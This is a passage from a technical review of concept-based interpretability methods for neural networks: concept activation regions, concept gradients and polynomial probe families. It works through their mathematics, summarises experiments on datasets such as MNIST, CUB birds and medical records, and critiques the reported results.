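3. Training the support vector classifier means solving an optimisation problem in which activations appear only inside kernel values. The problem is unchanged, so its solution has the same weights and the same constant. Every input stays on the same side of the boundary, which leaves the TCAR and overlap scores as they were.

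The guarantee covers rotations, reflections and shifts, but not stretching. Doubling a single activation and halving the readout's weights for it leaves the predictions identical but changes the distances, so the CAR may change. The guarantee gives CAR no advantage over a linear support vector machine, because when the space rotates, the flat boundary and the gradients rotate with it and the TCAV score stays the same.

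### Digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared CAR with the linear test on three networks. The first classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second classifies a single heartbeat from an electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal or abnormal. The third is Inception-V3, an image classifier that they trained further to recognise 200 bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset.

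| | MNIST | ECG | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| Concepts | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| Example of a concept | loop | fusion beat | white breast |
| Activations in the last hidden layer | 5 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Correlation of TCAR with true frequency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of TCAV with true frequency | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

For each concept, *Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework For Concept-Based Explanations* drew 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data. It fitted a CAR classifier with a Gaussian kernel and a linear CAV classifier at several layers, then measured the accuracy of both on a balanced test set of 100 examples. For digits and heartbeats, it repeated this ten times with new samples.

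The CAR classifiers were substantially more accurate overall, and their lead was largest in the deepest layers. Their accuracy tended to rise with depth. Most of the classifiers passed a permutation test, which compares them with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The exceptions were in two earlier layers of the bird network.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the pattern with Cover's theorem, which gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two labelled groups. Four points at the corners of a square can be divided in 16 ways, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. The other two both separate the striped animals from the plain ones, with the labels swapped. Earlier layers usually have more activations, and a flat boundary can produce more of the possible divisions when there are more dimensions.

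The theorem applies well to the digit network, because its last hidden layer has only five activations for ten digits. If each digit formed one tight cluster, there would be 1,024 ways to label the ten clusters, and a flat boundary could produce 764 of them. It would fail for the rest, about one in four, as it did in the smaller four-animal problem.

The bird network's result is harder to explain this way. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 activations, so a flat boundary could normally separate 400 training examples regardless of their labels. Cover's theorem is also about separating a given set of points, whereas the experiment measured accuracy on new ones. The fitting method may have contributed to the difference in accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the linear classifier by stochastic gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate and mostly default settings, but fitted CAR with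 a support vector solver. Because the comparison changed both the boundary's shape and the fitting method, it would have taken a linear support vector machine trained with the same solver to isolate the effect of the curved boundary.

CAR's lead over the linear classifier also depends on the network. In a repeat of the bird experiment on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, CAR reached 89% and the linear classifier 87%, each with an uncertainty of one percentage point, so a flat boundary would work almost as well for that network.

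### Scores against true concept frequencies

The correlations in the table come from a second experiment, in which Crabbé and van der Schaar used the last hidden layer to compute TCAR and TCAV scores for every class-concept pair. They compared each score with the share of the class's examples that had the concept according to human annotations. For instance, if 90% of the pictures of a species show a white breast, the ideal score here would be 0.9.

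TCAR was much closer to this ideal than TCAV on all three datasets. TCAV associated yellow wings with American crows, which are black, and missed the association between the digit 2 and curves. For heartbeats, TCAR, unlike TCAV, reflected the fact that fusion beats are rarer than other kinds of abnormal beat.

TCAR counts how many members of a class a concept classifier accepts, so any accurate classifier will produce scores close to the true frequencies. TCAV was not meant to estimate frequencies. If a concept appeared in every picture of a class but had no effect on the prediction, a TCAV score that differed from the frequency would be correct. A close match to the frequencies therefore doesn't show that TCAR is the better measure of what a network relies on.

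The last hidden layer is also a poor place to apply TCAV. In the digit and bird networks, only one linear step and the conversion to probabilities follow it, so the gradient probably varies less between examples than it would several layers earlier.

Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that are clearly associated with the classes, which favoured both methods. In the digit experiment, the concept label follows from the class, so every 8 counts as having a loop.

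### Altered images

To check whether TCAR scores are robust, Crabbé and van der Schaar altered some of the digit images with adversarial perturbations. These changed each pixel by at most 0.1 and were calculated to shift the network's prediction as much as possible. The correlation between TCAR and the true frequencies stayed at 0.99 when a fifth of the test images were altered, and fell to 0.97 when half were altered and 0.90 when all were.

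In a second test, they cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds, because a bird's habitat could easily reveal its species and therefore its colours. The correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, which suggests that the concept classifiers weren't relying much on the scenery.

The adversarial perturbations targeted the network's prediction, not the concept classifier. A more demanding test would alter images specifically to push them out of the CAR. Crabbé and van der Schaar also reported no TCAV scores for the altered images, so the tests can't show whether CAR is more robust than the linear method.

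### Prostate cancer grades

Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied concept activation regions to medical knowledge, using US records of 171,942 men diagnosed with prostate cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. They trained a small network to use each man's age, blood test result, clinical tumour stage and two Gleason scores to predict whether he died of the disease. Pathologists assign Gleason scores based on how abnormal the tumour tissue looks under a microscope.

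Doctors combine the two scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which indicates how likely the cancer is to spread:

| Grade | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | sum of 6 or less |
| 2 | primary 3, secondary 4 |
| 3 | primary 4, secondary 3 |
| 4 | sum of 8 |
| 5 | sum of 9 or more |

The network never received the grade itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar treated each grade as a concept and fitted a classifier for it to the network's last hidden layer, using 250 positive and 250 negative examples. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on new patients. Among the men who died, higher grades had higher TCAR scores, and the Gleason scores were the most important inputs to the concept density. Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that the network had implicitly learned the grading system.

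The study doesn't test the non-linear part of the method, because its classifiers used a linear kernel. An ordinary linear probe could have found the same flat boundaries. If anything, the high accuracy supports the linear assumption. The accuracy is slightly surprising, because a flat boundary can't separate a middle grade from those on either side if the grades simply lie in order along a line. The layer probably represents more about the tumour than a single scale of severity.

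"Discovered" is also too strong, because the grade is a simple function of two of the network's inputs. A probe might be able to work out the grade from a layer that merely passed those inputs on. The link between high grades and death is weak evidence too, because men with high-grade tumours do die more often. Sorting the patients by whether they died would show this pattern even if the network made poor predictions. A more convincing test would use a concept that isn't a short calculation from the inputs.

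### Later uses

In a later pilot study, *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš applied CAR to digit classifiers with three layers. The accuracy of the CAR classifiers rose towards the output, as in the original experiments. They also clustered the activations automatically and trained CAR classifiers to recognise the clusters, which was easier than recognising the four named concepts. This makes sense, because the members of a cluster are close together by construction, while the examples of a human concept may be scattered. They reported no linear classifiers for comparison.

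*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. It looks for labels for the 64 neurons of one layer, and uses the classifiers to check how well the layer represents the candidate concepts.

The most informative comparison is in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024), where Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues ran the original CAR code on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two image models, data2vec and a vision transformer. Crabbé and van der Schaar had tried language models only in a toy experiment on film reviews. The concepts came from public databases that arrange things in hierarchies, with apples under fruit and minivans under motor vehicles. The examples were photographs from Wikimedia Commons and sentences from Wikipedia,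 usually 200 positives and 200 negatives per concept.

Here the advantage of curved boundaries largely disappeared. CAR and the linear method had very similar accuracies, and in the later layers of data2vec they agreed on more than 80% of their classifications. Tětková and colleagues read this agreement as evidence that the choice of method matters little. The similar accuracies are better evidence for that. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 82% of cases, so the agreement alone doesn't establish that the two methods draw the same boundary.

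A change of data also affected both methods about equally. Tětková and colleagues trained classifiers on the Wikimedia photographs and tested them on a separate labelled collection. In the later layers of data2vec, accuracy was 65 to 85%, or 73 to 97% if the network had been trained further on labelled images. Accuracy on Wikimedia photographs was 80 to 90%.

CAR did have an advantage on one task. Tětková and colleagues trained classifiers on a broad concept such as "fruit" and tested them on examples of narrower ones, such as apples and berries. In later layers, the CAR classifiers often placed these examples in the region of the broad concept. The linear classifiers' results varied widely from one layer to the next, even though the directions of the CAVs were fairly stable. One would expect a broad concept with many different members to form several clusters, so this is some support for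 the idea behind CAR. For "sport", the broadest of the three concepts they tested, the examples were more spread out and matched the concept hierarchy less closely.

These language models are small and old by current standards. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) also divides the activations of language models into regions, but it fits those regions without concept sets. It uses a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model in which each region has its own centre and a few directions along which its members vary. The model therefore describes variation within a region, whereas a CAR classifier only classifies points as inside or outside.

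## How does a concept gradient handle any differentiable concept?

A concept gradient (CG) takes the readout into account, unlike a TCAR score. It estimates the derivative of the prediction with respect to the concept, such as how fast the zebra score rises as a photograph becomes slightly more striped.

The preprint *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The same five researchers later published a revision, *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023), with different experimental results. *Concept Gradients* criticises TCAR for ignoring how the concept and the prediction interact, which could lead a user to explain a prediction by a spurious correlation.

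The method represents a concept as a function q that takes in activations and returns a number. Any differentiable function will do, including a neural network or the concept density from the previous section. If the chosen layer is the input, q can also be an explicit formula, such as one for the perimeter of a cell. The yes-or-no output of a support vector classifier won't work here, just as it won't work for saliency maps.

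### From the chain rule to the formula

Suppose first that the layer has only one activation, h. The chain rule gives the derivative of the prediction l with respect to the concept q:

$$\frac{dl}{dq} = \frac{dl}{dh} \cdot \frac{dh}{dq} = \frac{l'(h)}{q'(h)}$$

If the zebra score rises by 6 per unit of h and stripedness by 2, the zebra score rises by 3 per unit of stripedness. The formula works wherever q′(h) isn't zero.

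A real layer has thousands of activations, so both derivatives become lists of numbers and one can't simply divide them. There are also infinitely many steps through activation space that raise the concept by the same small amount δ. CG uses the shortest one, which runs along the gradient of q:

$$\Delta h = \delta \, \frac{\nabla q(h)}{\|\nabla q(h)\|^2}$$

Taking the dot product of this step with ∇q(h) gives δ, so the concept does rise by the right amount. Taking its dot product with the gradient of the class score, and dividing by δ, gives the concept gradient for a single concept:

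$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \frac{\nabla q(h) \cdot \nabla l_k(h)}{\|\nabla q(h)\|^2}$$

Bai and colleagues prove that every smooth way of turning a change in the concept into a change in the activations consists of this shortest step plus some movement perpendicular to ∇q. The perpendicular movement, which CG sets to zero, has no immediate effect on the concept but may affect the prediction.

For several concepts at once, ∇q becomes a matrix with one column per concept, and the general formula is:

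$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \nabla q(h)^{\dagger} \, \nabla l_k(h)$$

The dagger stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which extends matrix inversion to matrices that have no ordinary inverse. If no concept's gradient is a linear combination of the others, the pseudo-inverse equals (∇qᵀ∇q)⁻¹∇qᵀ. Each entry of the concept gradient is then the effect of raising one concept while holding the other listed concepts fixed.

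CG is exact if the prediction depends on the activations only through the concept. In that case l_k(h) = p(q(h)) for some function p, so ∇l_k is p′ times ∇q, and the formula returns p′. But a zebra score depends on more than stripes, so the choice of step matters for most concepts.

### Straight and curved concepts

With a linear concept function, q(h) = w · h + b, the gradient of q is w at every point. The formula then gives the sensitivity from the linear test, S_k(x), divided by the length of w:

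$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \frac{w \cdot \nabla l_k(h)}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{S_k(x)}{\|w\|}$$

The length of w is positive, so the two numbers have the same sign. Bai and colleagues score a whole class using the same count as the TCAV test, so for a linear q their score equals the TCAV score.

Dividing by ‖w‖ affects comparisons between concepts. In an example by Bai and colleagues, the prediction is 10h₁ + h₂, the first concept is 100h₁ and the second is h₂. Raising the first concept by 1 means increasing h₁ by 0.01, which raises the prediction by 0.1. Raising the second concept by 1 raises the prediction by 1. CG returns these values, 0.1 and 1, while the linear test returns 10 and 1, which reverses the order. However, CG depends on the scale of q. Doubling q's outputs would halve CG, and one unit of stripedness has no clear meaning when the labels are only "striped" and "not striped".

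For the four animals from earlier, let stripedness be the curved function q = h₁ × h₂, which is positive for the tigers and zebras, and suppose the tiger score is h₁ + h₂. The gradient of q is (h₂, h₁). At the tiger point (1, 1), CG is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so increasing stripedness raises the tiger score. At the zebra point (−1, −1), CG is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, because stripedness increases there in the direction away from the tigers. A single CAV would give the same value at both points, because the gradient of this tiger score is the same everywhere.

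The example also shows that a large CG may mean only that q is nearly flat at the point where CG is computed. At (0.1, 0.1), the gradient of q is very short and CG is 0.2/0.02 = 10. At the origin, the formula divides by zero. Averaging CG over eight slightly altered copies of each input made little difference in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

Other researchers use the gradient of a non-linear probe as a direction that changes from point to point. *WAQS* (2026) fits a quadratic probe to a language model's activations and steers the model along the probe's gradient, recalculating it for every token. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) similarly uses a neural-network probe to change the properties of generated molecules, and treats the direction as a hypothesis to test on the finished molecule.

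### Training the concept function

Users rarely have a formula for a concept, so they usually have to train q on labelled examples. Bai and colleagues copy the network, freeze the copy's layers up to the chosen one, and fine-tune the rest to predict the concept instead of the class. Because both networks share the frozen layers, the readout and q take the same activations as input.

The training of q starts from the original weights because activations often contain the same information more than once. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal the stripedness of every photograph, and the readout uses only h₁. The functions q = h₁ and q = h₂ predict the concept equally well, but the first gives a CG of 1 and the second gives 0. The user can't tell from q's accuracy which function training has found. A q that begins as a copy of the readout is more likely to rely on the same activations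 as the readout.

A flexible q also needs more labelled data than a linear probe, because it can overfit more easily. More flexibility than necessary doesn't seem to help. Bai and colleagues made q deeper by duplicating blocks of a ResNet-50 up to four times, but its accuracy on the concepts stayed at about 79%.

### Choosing the layer

The same training procedure selects the layer:

1. Copy the network, freeze all of it except the last layer, and train that layer on the concept labels.
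2. Measure the accuracy on examples that weren't used for training.
3. Unfreeze the layer before it and train again.
4. Stop when unfreezing more layers no longer improves the accuracy.

In the formula, h stands for the activations that enter the earliest unfrozen layer. Bai and colleagues want the latest layer that still contains all of the input's information about the concept. Later layers have discarded some of that information, while earlier ones contain more redundant information, so q has more ways to predict the concept without using what the readout uses. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, the gradients of q varied more if fine-tuning started from an earlier layer.

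If only the last layer is unfrozen, q is linear and CG reduces to the linear test. In the preprint, the last layer was the best layer for the linear test and the worst for CG. Also in the preprint, CG generally performed best where the accuracy of q levelled off, which is consistent with the rule. In the published version, performance peaked at the penultimate layer, and fine-tuning more layers could make q more accurate without improving the scores. The rule is therefore a reasonable default, but a user can't assume that a more accurate q gives a better concept gradient.

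### Two sine curves

To test CG where the right answer is known, the preprint used two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each between −1.65 and 1.65. Two sine curves define the concepts, and the target is a weighted sum of them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_0 &= \sin(0.5388\,x_0) \\
c_1 &= \sin(0.9198\,x_1) \\
y &= 0.3633\,c_0 + 0.2271\,c_1
\end{aligned}
$$

The derivative of y is therefore 0.3633 with respect to the first concept and 0.2271 with respect to the second, for every input. Bai and colleagues trained one network with four hidden layers to predict y and two more networks to predict the concepts. They computed CG from the networks' gradients and compared it with CAVs from the first three hidden layers.

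The mean squared error was 0.0036 for CG and 0.035 for the best CAV. Their square roots give typical errors of about 0.06 for CG and 0.19 for the CAV. The CAV's error is large compared with the true values of 0.36 and 0.23.

The experiment confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but it is an easy case. Each concept depends on its own input, so the shortest step that raises one concept does not change the other. Both curves rise steadily over the whole range of inputs, so a single threshold on x₁ would perfectly separate high values of c₁ from low ones, although Bai and colleagues present the result as a failure of linear separability. Some of the CAV's error may also come from a mismatch in units, because the linear test measures the effect of a fixed-length step in activation space, while the true answer is the effect per unit of the concept. The published version omits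 this experiment.

### Birds and their attributes

The main test uses the CUB bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour as concepts. For each photograph, Bai and colleagues ranked the concepts by CG and checked how many of the attributes listed for that bird came near the top. They call this measure recall@30 when it covers the top 30. A method can score well by finding concepts that are present, even if they don't affect the prediction.

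The published version reports separate results for single photographs and for whole species, while the preprint gives one figure per network:

| Recall@30 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, linear test | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Preprint, CG | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Published, photographs, linear test | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Published, photographs, CG | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
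| Published, species, linear test | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Published, species, CG | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

CG did better in every comparison, but the size of its lead is uncertain. According to the preprint's introduction, the best CG result beats the best CAV result by 6%, but the preprint's table shows a gap of 25 percentage points. The published version reports average gains of 7.9% for single photographs and 21.7% for species, which match its table if read as percentage points. The lead for single photographs is therefore much smaller than the preprint's table suggested.

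The reported recall also doesn't match its definition. Both figures are supposedly the number of correct concepts divided by the length of the list. Bai and colleagues say each photograph has 30 to 40 attributes, so a list of 50 could score at most 0.8, but they report up to 0.96. They must have divided by something else, perhaps the number of attributes present. A random ranking would probably score about 0.3 on the top 30.

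The labels make the task easier for CG as well. Every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a q that starts as a copy of a species classifier can predict "white breast" by recognising the species. The gradient of q may then resemble that of the species score even if the network has no separate representation of white breasts.

An ablation (a test that changes one part of the method at a time) shows how much the results depend on the copying. The researchers computed CG at the pixels, the only layer that networks of different designs share. When the network to explain was an Inception-v3, recall@30 was 0.87 if q was also an Inception-v3, 0.54 if it was a ResNet-50 and 0.49 if it was a VGG16. Starting q from general image-recognition weights instead of the bird classifier's weights reduced recall from 0.87 to 0.58, although q's accuracy at predicting the concepts fell only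 from 97% to 92%. These figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so they probably come from the preprint's experiments.

Bai and colleagues compared CG with the plain dot product and two other versions, and found that changing how the gradients are scaled made almost no difference. On Inception-v3, recall@30 for photographs ranged from 0.60 to 0.61, and for species it was 0.783 in all four cases. The species results had to be identical because the species score counts only signs, which don't change when divided by a positive number.

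### One concept at a time

Applying the general formula to all 112 concepts jointly worked badly. In the preprint, recall@30 on Inception-v3 fell from 0.98 to 0.31. In the published version, it fell from 0.61 to 0.35 for photographs and from 0.78 to 0.41 for species. Some of these results are barely better than a random ranking.

In a small example by Bai and colleagues, the prediction is h₁ + h₂, and the two concepts are h₁ and h₁ + 0.1h₂, which are almost the same. Their concept gradients are 1 and 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09 when computed separately (the paper prints 1.01 for the second), but −9 and 10 when computed jointly.

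The joint answer is correct if the second concept is held fixed. Raising h₁ by 1 then requires lowering h₂ by 10, so the prediction falls by 9. But this is hardly what someone wants to know when asking whether a concept matters. Bird attributes also overlap, as do the concepts in most lists people would draw up, so changing one attribute while holding the other 111 fixed may require an equally strange step.

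Bai and colleagues recommend the separate calculation because it agrees better with the human labels. However, it can give two overlapping concepts high scores when the network uses only one of them.

### Complications after a heart attack

The published version also includes a medical case study based on the records of 1,700 heart attack patients. One network used 112 measurements and items of medical history to predict whether a patient died. Other networks predicted complications from the same inputs and served as the concept functions. The researchers averaged CG over the patients for each of 11 complications and compared the results with the medical literature.

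CG gave its highest scores to a repeat heart attack (3.47) and chronic heart failure (3.27), and its lowest to angina after the attack (−1.40), which roughly matches the literature. The linear test gave chronic heart failure a negative score (−1.26). However, CG ranked rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, only fourth, below atrial fibrillation, while the linear test ranked it first.

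The overall agreement, which Bai and colleagues see as support for CG, is weak support because the comparison assumes that the network learned the medically correct risks. If the network had underestimated the danger of a rupture, a low score would accurately describe it.

### Why the shortest step?

CG takes the shortest of infinitely many possible steps, and Bai and colleagues defend this choice with an example. One activation represents an object's colour and another represents its shape. The concept is colour, and the prediction is colour minus shape. A user who changes the colour by 1 could also change the shape by α, which would change the prediction by 1 − α. The effect of colour is 1, so α should be 0. The shortest step gives this answer because it doesn't change the shape.

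This works because colour and shape lie on separate, perpendicular axes. Consider an invented layer in which the concept depends on both activations, q = h₁ + h₂, but the prediction uses only the first, l = h₁. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so CG is 1/2. Here are three ways to raise the concept by 1:

| Step | Change in h₁ | Change in h₂ | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
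| Through h₂ alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortest step (CG) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The definition of the concept doesn't favour the third row. The right answer depends on how h₁ and h₂ change when the concept changes in real photographs, and neither gradient contains that information. Bai and colleagues argue that using the smallest change avoids overestimating a concept's importance, but CG would overestimate it here if real changes in the concept went through h₂.

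Their second, more geometric reason is that the step should point as nearly as possible in the direction in which q increases fastest. This doesn't settle the matter either, because that direction depends on how one measures distance in activation space.

### The effect of changing the scale

Like a CAR, a concept gradient (CG) can change when someone rescales one activation and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. Multiplying h₂ by 10 gives a new activation h₂′ = 10h₂, so the concept becomes h₁ + 0.1h₂′. Its gradient is then (1, 0.1), and CG becomes 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. Dividing h₂ by 10 instead lowers CG to 1/101 ≈ 0.01. Rescaling one activation can therefore move CG almost anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing the network's predictions.

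Rescaling an activation can even change the sign of CG. If the prediction is 2h₁ − h₂ and the concept is still h₁ + h₂, CG is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. After halving the scale of h₂, the gradients of the prediction and the concept are (2, −2) and (1, 2), and CG is (2 − 4)/5 = −0.4. The score for a whole class counts the signs of CG, so it can change too.

In the earlier example with the concepts 100h₁ and h₂, CG gave the right answer at any scale, but only because each concept depended on a single activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that CG depends on how the input is represented, and they leave an invariant method for future work. They suspect that extreme differences in scale are rare in well-trained networks, because recall barely changed in their own scaling comparisons. However, those comparisons changed how they normalised the gradients, not the scale of the activations.

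Linear methods have a related problem. A linear classifier's weights show how to read a concept from the activations, but not necessarily how the activations change when the concept does, because the weights also cancel unrelated variation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Navigating Neural Space* with two simulated activations. When they stretched the axis that contained the concept by a factor of 1,000, the classifier's weights turned away from the true direction, while the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples stayed aligned with it.

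Pahde and colleagues found the same on three image datasets with known concepts built in. At every convolutional layer of a VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, though the classifier separated the examples better. With a linear q, CG steps along the classifier's weights. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), these weights and the difference of means have the same direction in general only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

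*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the difficulty more generally. Stretching or mixing the activations changes the weights of a probe differently from the directions for moving the activations. Converting one into the other requires an additional choice, such as a measure of distance. CG makes this conversion when it uses the gradient of q as a step, with ordinary straight-line distance as its measure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues that chooses a different geometry, in which the directions for reading and changing a concept match.

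One could also measure each activation in units of its own standard deviation over a set of photographs. If h₁ and h₂ vary independently, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the concept gradient in the example with l = h₁ becomes σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). This is 0.9 if σ₁ is three times σ₂, and 0.5 if they are equal. Multiplying h₂ by 10 no longer changes the result, because the unit used to measure h₂ grows by the same factor. The result would then depend on the user's choice of photographs, but at least the user could report that choice.

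## Which non-linear probes are defensible, and why?

CAR classifiers and concept gradients can both change when an activation is rescaled and the readout is adjusted to compensate, even though the network's predictions stay the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) therefore proposes choosing probes from families that can still produce the same scores after any such change, and concludes that these are families of polynomials. However, the argument doesn't cover every probe that researchers use.

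### Shapes and parameters

The families differ in the boundaries they can draw and in how many numbers the user has to fit. For a layer with d activations:

| Probe | What it can draw | Numbers to fit | If d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one flat boundary | d + 1 | 1,025 |
| Full quadratic | ellipsoids, hyperboloids, pairs of planes | (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 | 525,825 |
| Full cubic | surfaces that cross a straight line up to three times | (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/6 | about 180 million |
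| Neural network, 64 hidden units | flat pieces joined at the edges | 64(d + 2) + 1 | 65,665 |
| Gaussian kernel, 400 examples | any shape, given enough examples | 401 | 401 |
| Structural probe, 64 rows | a distance between two words | 64d | 65,536 |

The kernel classifier's figure of 401 is misleadingly small, because the classifier must also store the activations of its support vectors and becomes more flexible with every training example.

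A polynomial of degree n changes sign at most n times along a straight line and at most 2n times around a circle. On a line, a quadratic probe can therefore pick out two clusters with negatives between them, but three clusters with negatives in both gaps require degree four. On the weekday circle, a quadratic probe could separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days, and a cubic one could pick out any group of days.

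Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree, in which words are one or more steps apart. The structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 learns a matrix B such that ‖B(h − h′)‖² approximates the number of steps between two words with activations h and h′. B is a linear map, but the squared distance is quadratic in the activations. Lee and Kondor also cite a later, non-linear version by White and colleagues that has the same number of parameters.

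### Networks with identical outputs

Lee and Kondor start with a thought experiment. Suppose two networks give the same scores to every input. Their last layers have d activations each, h and h′, and each network computes its scores from these activations with a matrix and a list of constants:

$$\Lambda' h' + \beta' = \Lambda h + \beta$$

If the readout Λ′ has d linearly independent rows, one can keep just those rows (marked with a subscript d) and solve for h′:

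$$h' = (\Lambda'_d)^{-1}(\Lambda_d h + \beta_d - \beta'_d) = Mh + t$$

So h′ is an affine function of h, meaning a linear map M followed by a shift t. M is invertible as long as the activations of both networks vary in all d directions. The two last layers then contain the same information in different coordinates.

The result also holds for networks that output probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities for an input can have scores that differ by the same constant for every output, but subtracting one output's score from another's removes that constant.

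Suppose a probe f reads a concept from h. The function f(M⁻¹(h′ − t)) gives exactly the same scores from h′. If a family of probes contains f but not this counterpart, a user might conclude that only one of the two networks represents the concept. Lee and Kondor therefore want a family that contains every such counterpart of its members.

### Why polynomials?

That requirement isn't strict enough, because the set of all continuous functions meets it too. A probe that can be any continuous function may succeed through its own flexibility. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be finite-dimensional, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. For linear probes, the list is 1, h₁, h₂, …, h_d.

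They prove that any family of continuous functions that meets both requirements, and contains more than the zero function, consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree one. The proof uses shifts, stretches and mixtures of the activations:

1. If the family contains f(h), it also contains the shifted function f(h + δ), and so the difference between them divided by δ. A finite-dimensional family contains the limits of its members, so it contains the derivatives of f as well.
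2. Repeated differentiation can't keep producing independent functions, because the family has only finitely many. This leaves sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, such as h²e^{μh}. Sines and cosines are included, with imaginary μ.
3. Stretching the activations by a factor s turns e^{μh} into e^{sμh}. Every s gives another independent function, and a finite-dimensional family can't contain infinitely many of them. So μ must be zero, which leaves only polynomials.
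4. A family that contains h₁² must also contain h₂² and (h₁ + h₂)², and therefore the product h₁h₂. Differentiating adds h₁ and 1. In the same way, one polynomial of the highest degree brings in every other polynomial of that degree or lower.

### Limits of the theorem

The argument applies to the last layer, which is followed only by a linear step and perhaps a conversion to probabilities. Most concept tests are run on earlier layers. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the relevant changes of coordinates may differ there or hold only approximately, which could allow richer probes.

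The two networks must also have identical outputs and the same number of activations in their last layers, which is rare for separately trained models. If the outputs are only similar, with scores that differ by ε (a root mean square over the inputs), a linear map of the first network's activations matches the second network's to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second network's readout. This guarantee is weak if some direction in the second network's activation space barely affects its scores.

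The finite-dimensional requirement excludes some probe families that pass the affine test, such as neural networks with 64 hidden units. These networks pass because they start with a linear step and add constants, so the first layer can absorb any M and t. The theorem leaves them out because adding two of them generally produces a network with 128 hidden units, so the family isn't closed under addition. Their exclusion is therefore no reason to think that neural-network probes depend on the choice of coordinates. The structural probe also passes the affine test, since the shift cancels in h − h′ and B can absorb M.

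A finite-dimensional probe can still be large. A full quadratic probe on 1,024 activations has over half a million coefficients, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. Users still need control tasks to check whether the probe has learned the concept by itself.

### Shrinking one axis

Kernel classifiers with a fixed width fail the affine test. Rotations, reflections and shifts don't affect them, but stretching does. In the four-animal example, suppose the network stores h₂ at a tenth of its former size and the readout multiplies it by ten. The tiger is now at (1, 0.1) and the lion at (1, −0.1), only 0.2 apart. With γ still at 1, their closeness rises from 0.018 to 0.96, and the density at the tiger point falls from about 0.48 to about 0.02:

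$$\rho(1, 0.1) \approx \frac{1 + 0.018}{2} - \frac{0.961 + 0.018}{2} \approx 0.02$$

The sign is still correct, but the margin is almost gone. If real photographs vary along h₁ by more than 0.2, a lion's nearest neighbour may well be a tiger. A quadratic probe avoids this by multiplying its h₁h₂ coefficient by ten, which restores the original scores.

Retuning the width separates the tiger and the lion again, but it also narrows the kernel along h₁, which hasn't shrunk. The kernel squares γ, so with γ = 10 the closeness of two points becomes exp(−100‖h − h′‖²). The closeness of the tiger and the lion returns to 0.018, and the density at the tiger point rises to 0.49. But the closeness between the tiger example and a tiger photograph 0.3 away along h₁ falls from 0.91 to 0.0001, so the classifier would need many more examples to cover the same area.

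Standardising works better here. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation restores the original coordinates and the density of 0.48. This corrects for stretching along the axes, but not for mixing between them. If the network instead stores h₁ and h₁ + 0.1h₂, both have standard deviations close to 1, so dividing by them changes little, and the density at the tiger point is still 0.02.

Whitening also deals with mixing. It makes the activations uncorrelated and gives them the same variance in every direction. If two sets of activations differ by an invertible affine map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect a Gaussian kernel. In both examples, whitening brings the density back to 0.48. A whitened kernel classifier therefore passes the affine test, although it isn't finite-dimensional.

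Whitening needs more examples than activations. With 400 photographs and 2,048 activations, most directions have no measured variance to rescale. Unlabelled photographs can supply the missing examples, because whitening doesn't use the concept labels. Whitening also enlarges directions that contain mostly noise, so a user should check whether it reduces accuracy on new examples.

### Low-rank quadratic probes

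A full quadratic probe quickly becomes impractical as the number of activations grows. For Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 activations per layer, Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to train a quadratic probe that tells singular words from plural ones. A linear probe took 38 seconds and was equally accurate (92% balanced accuracy). With 768 activations per layer, the full quadratic probe exceeded their computing budget.

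They recommend a low-rank version, which limits the number of products:

$$f(h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \alpha_r (u_r \cdot h + a_r)(v_r \cdot h + b_r) + w \cdot h + c$$

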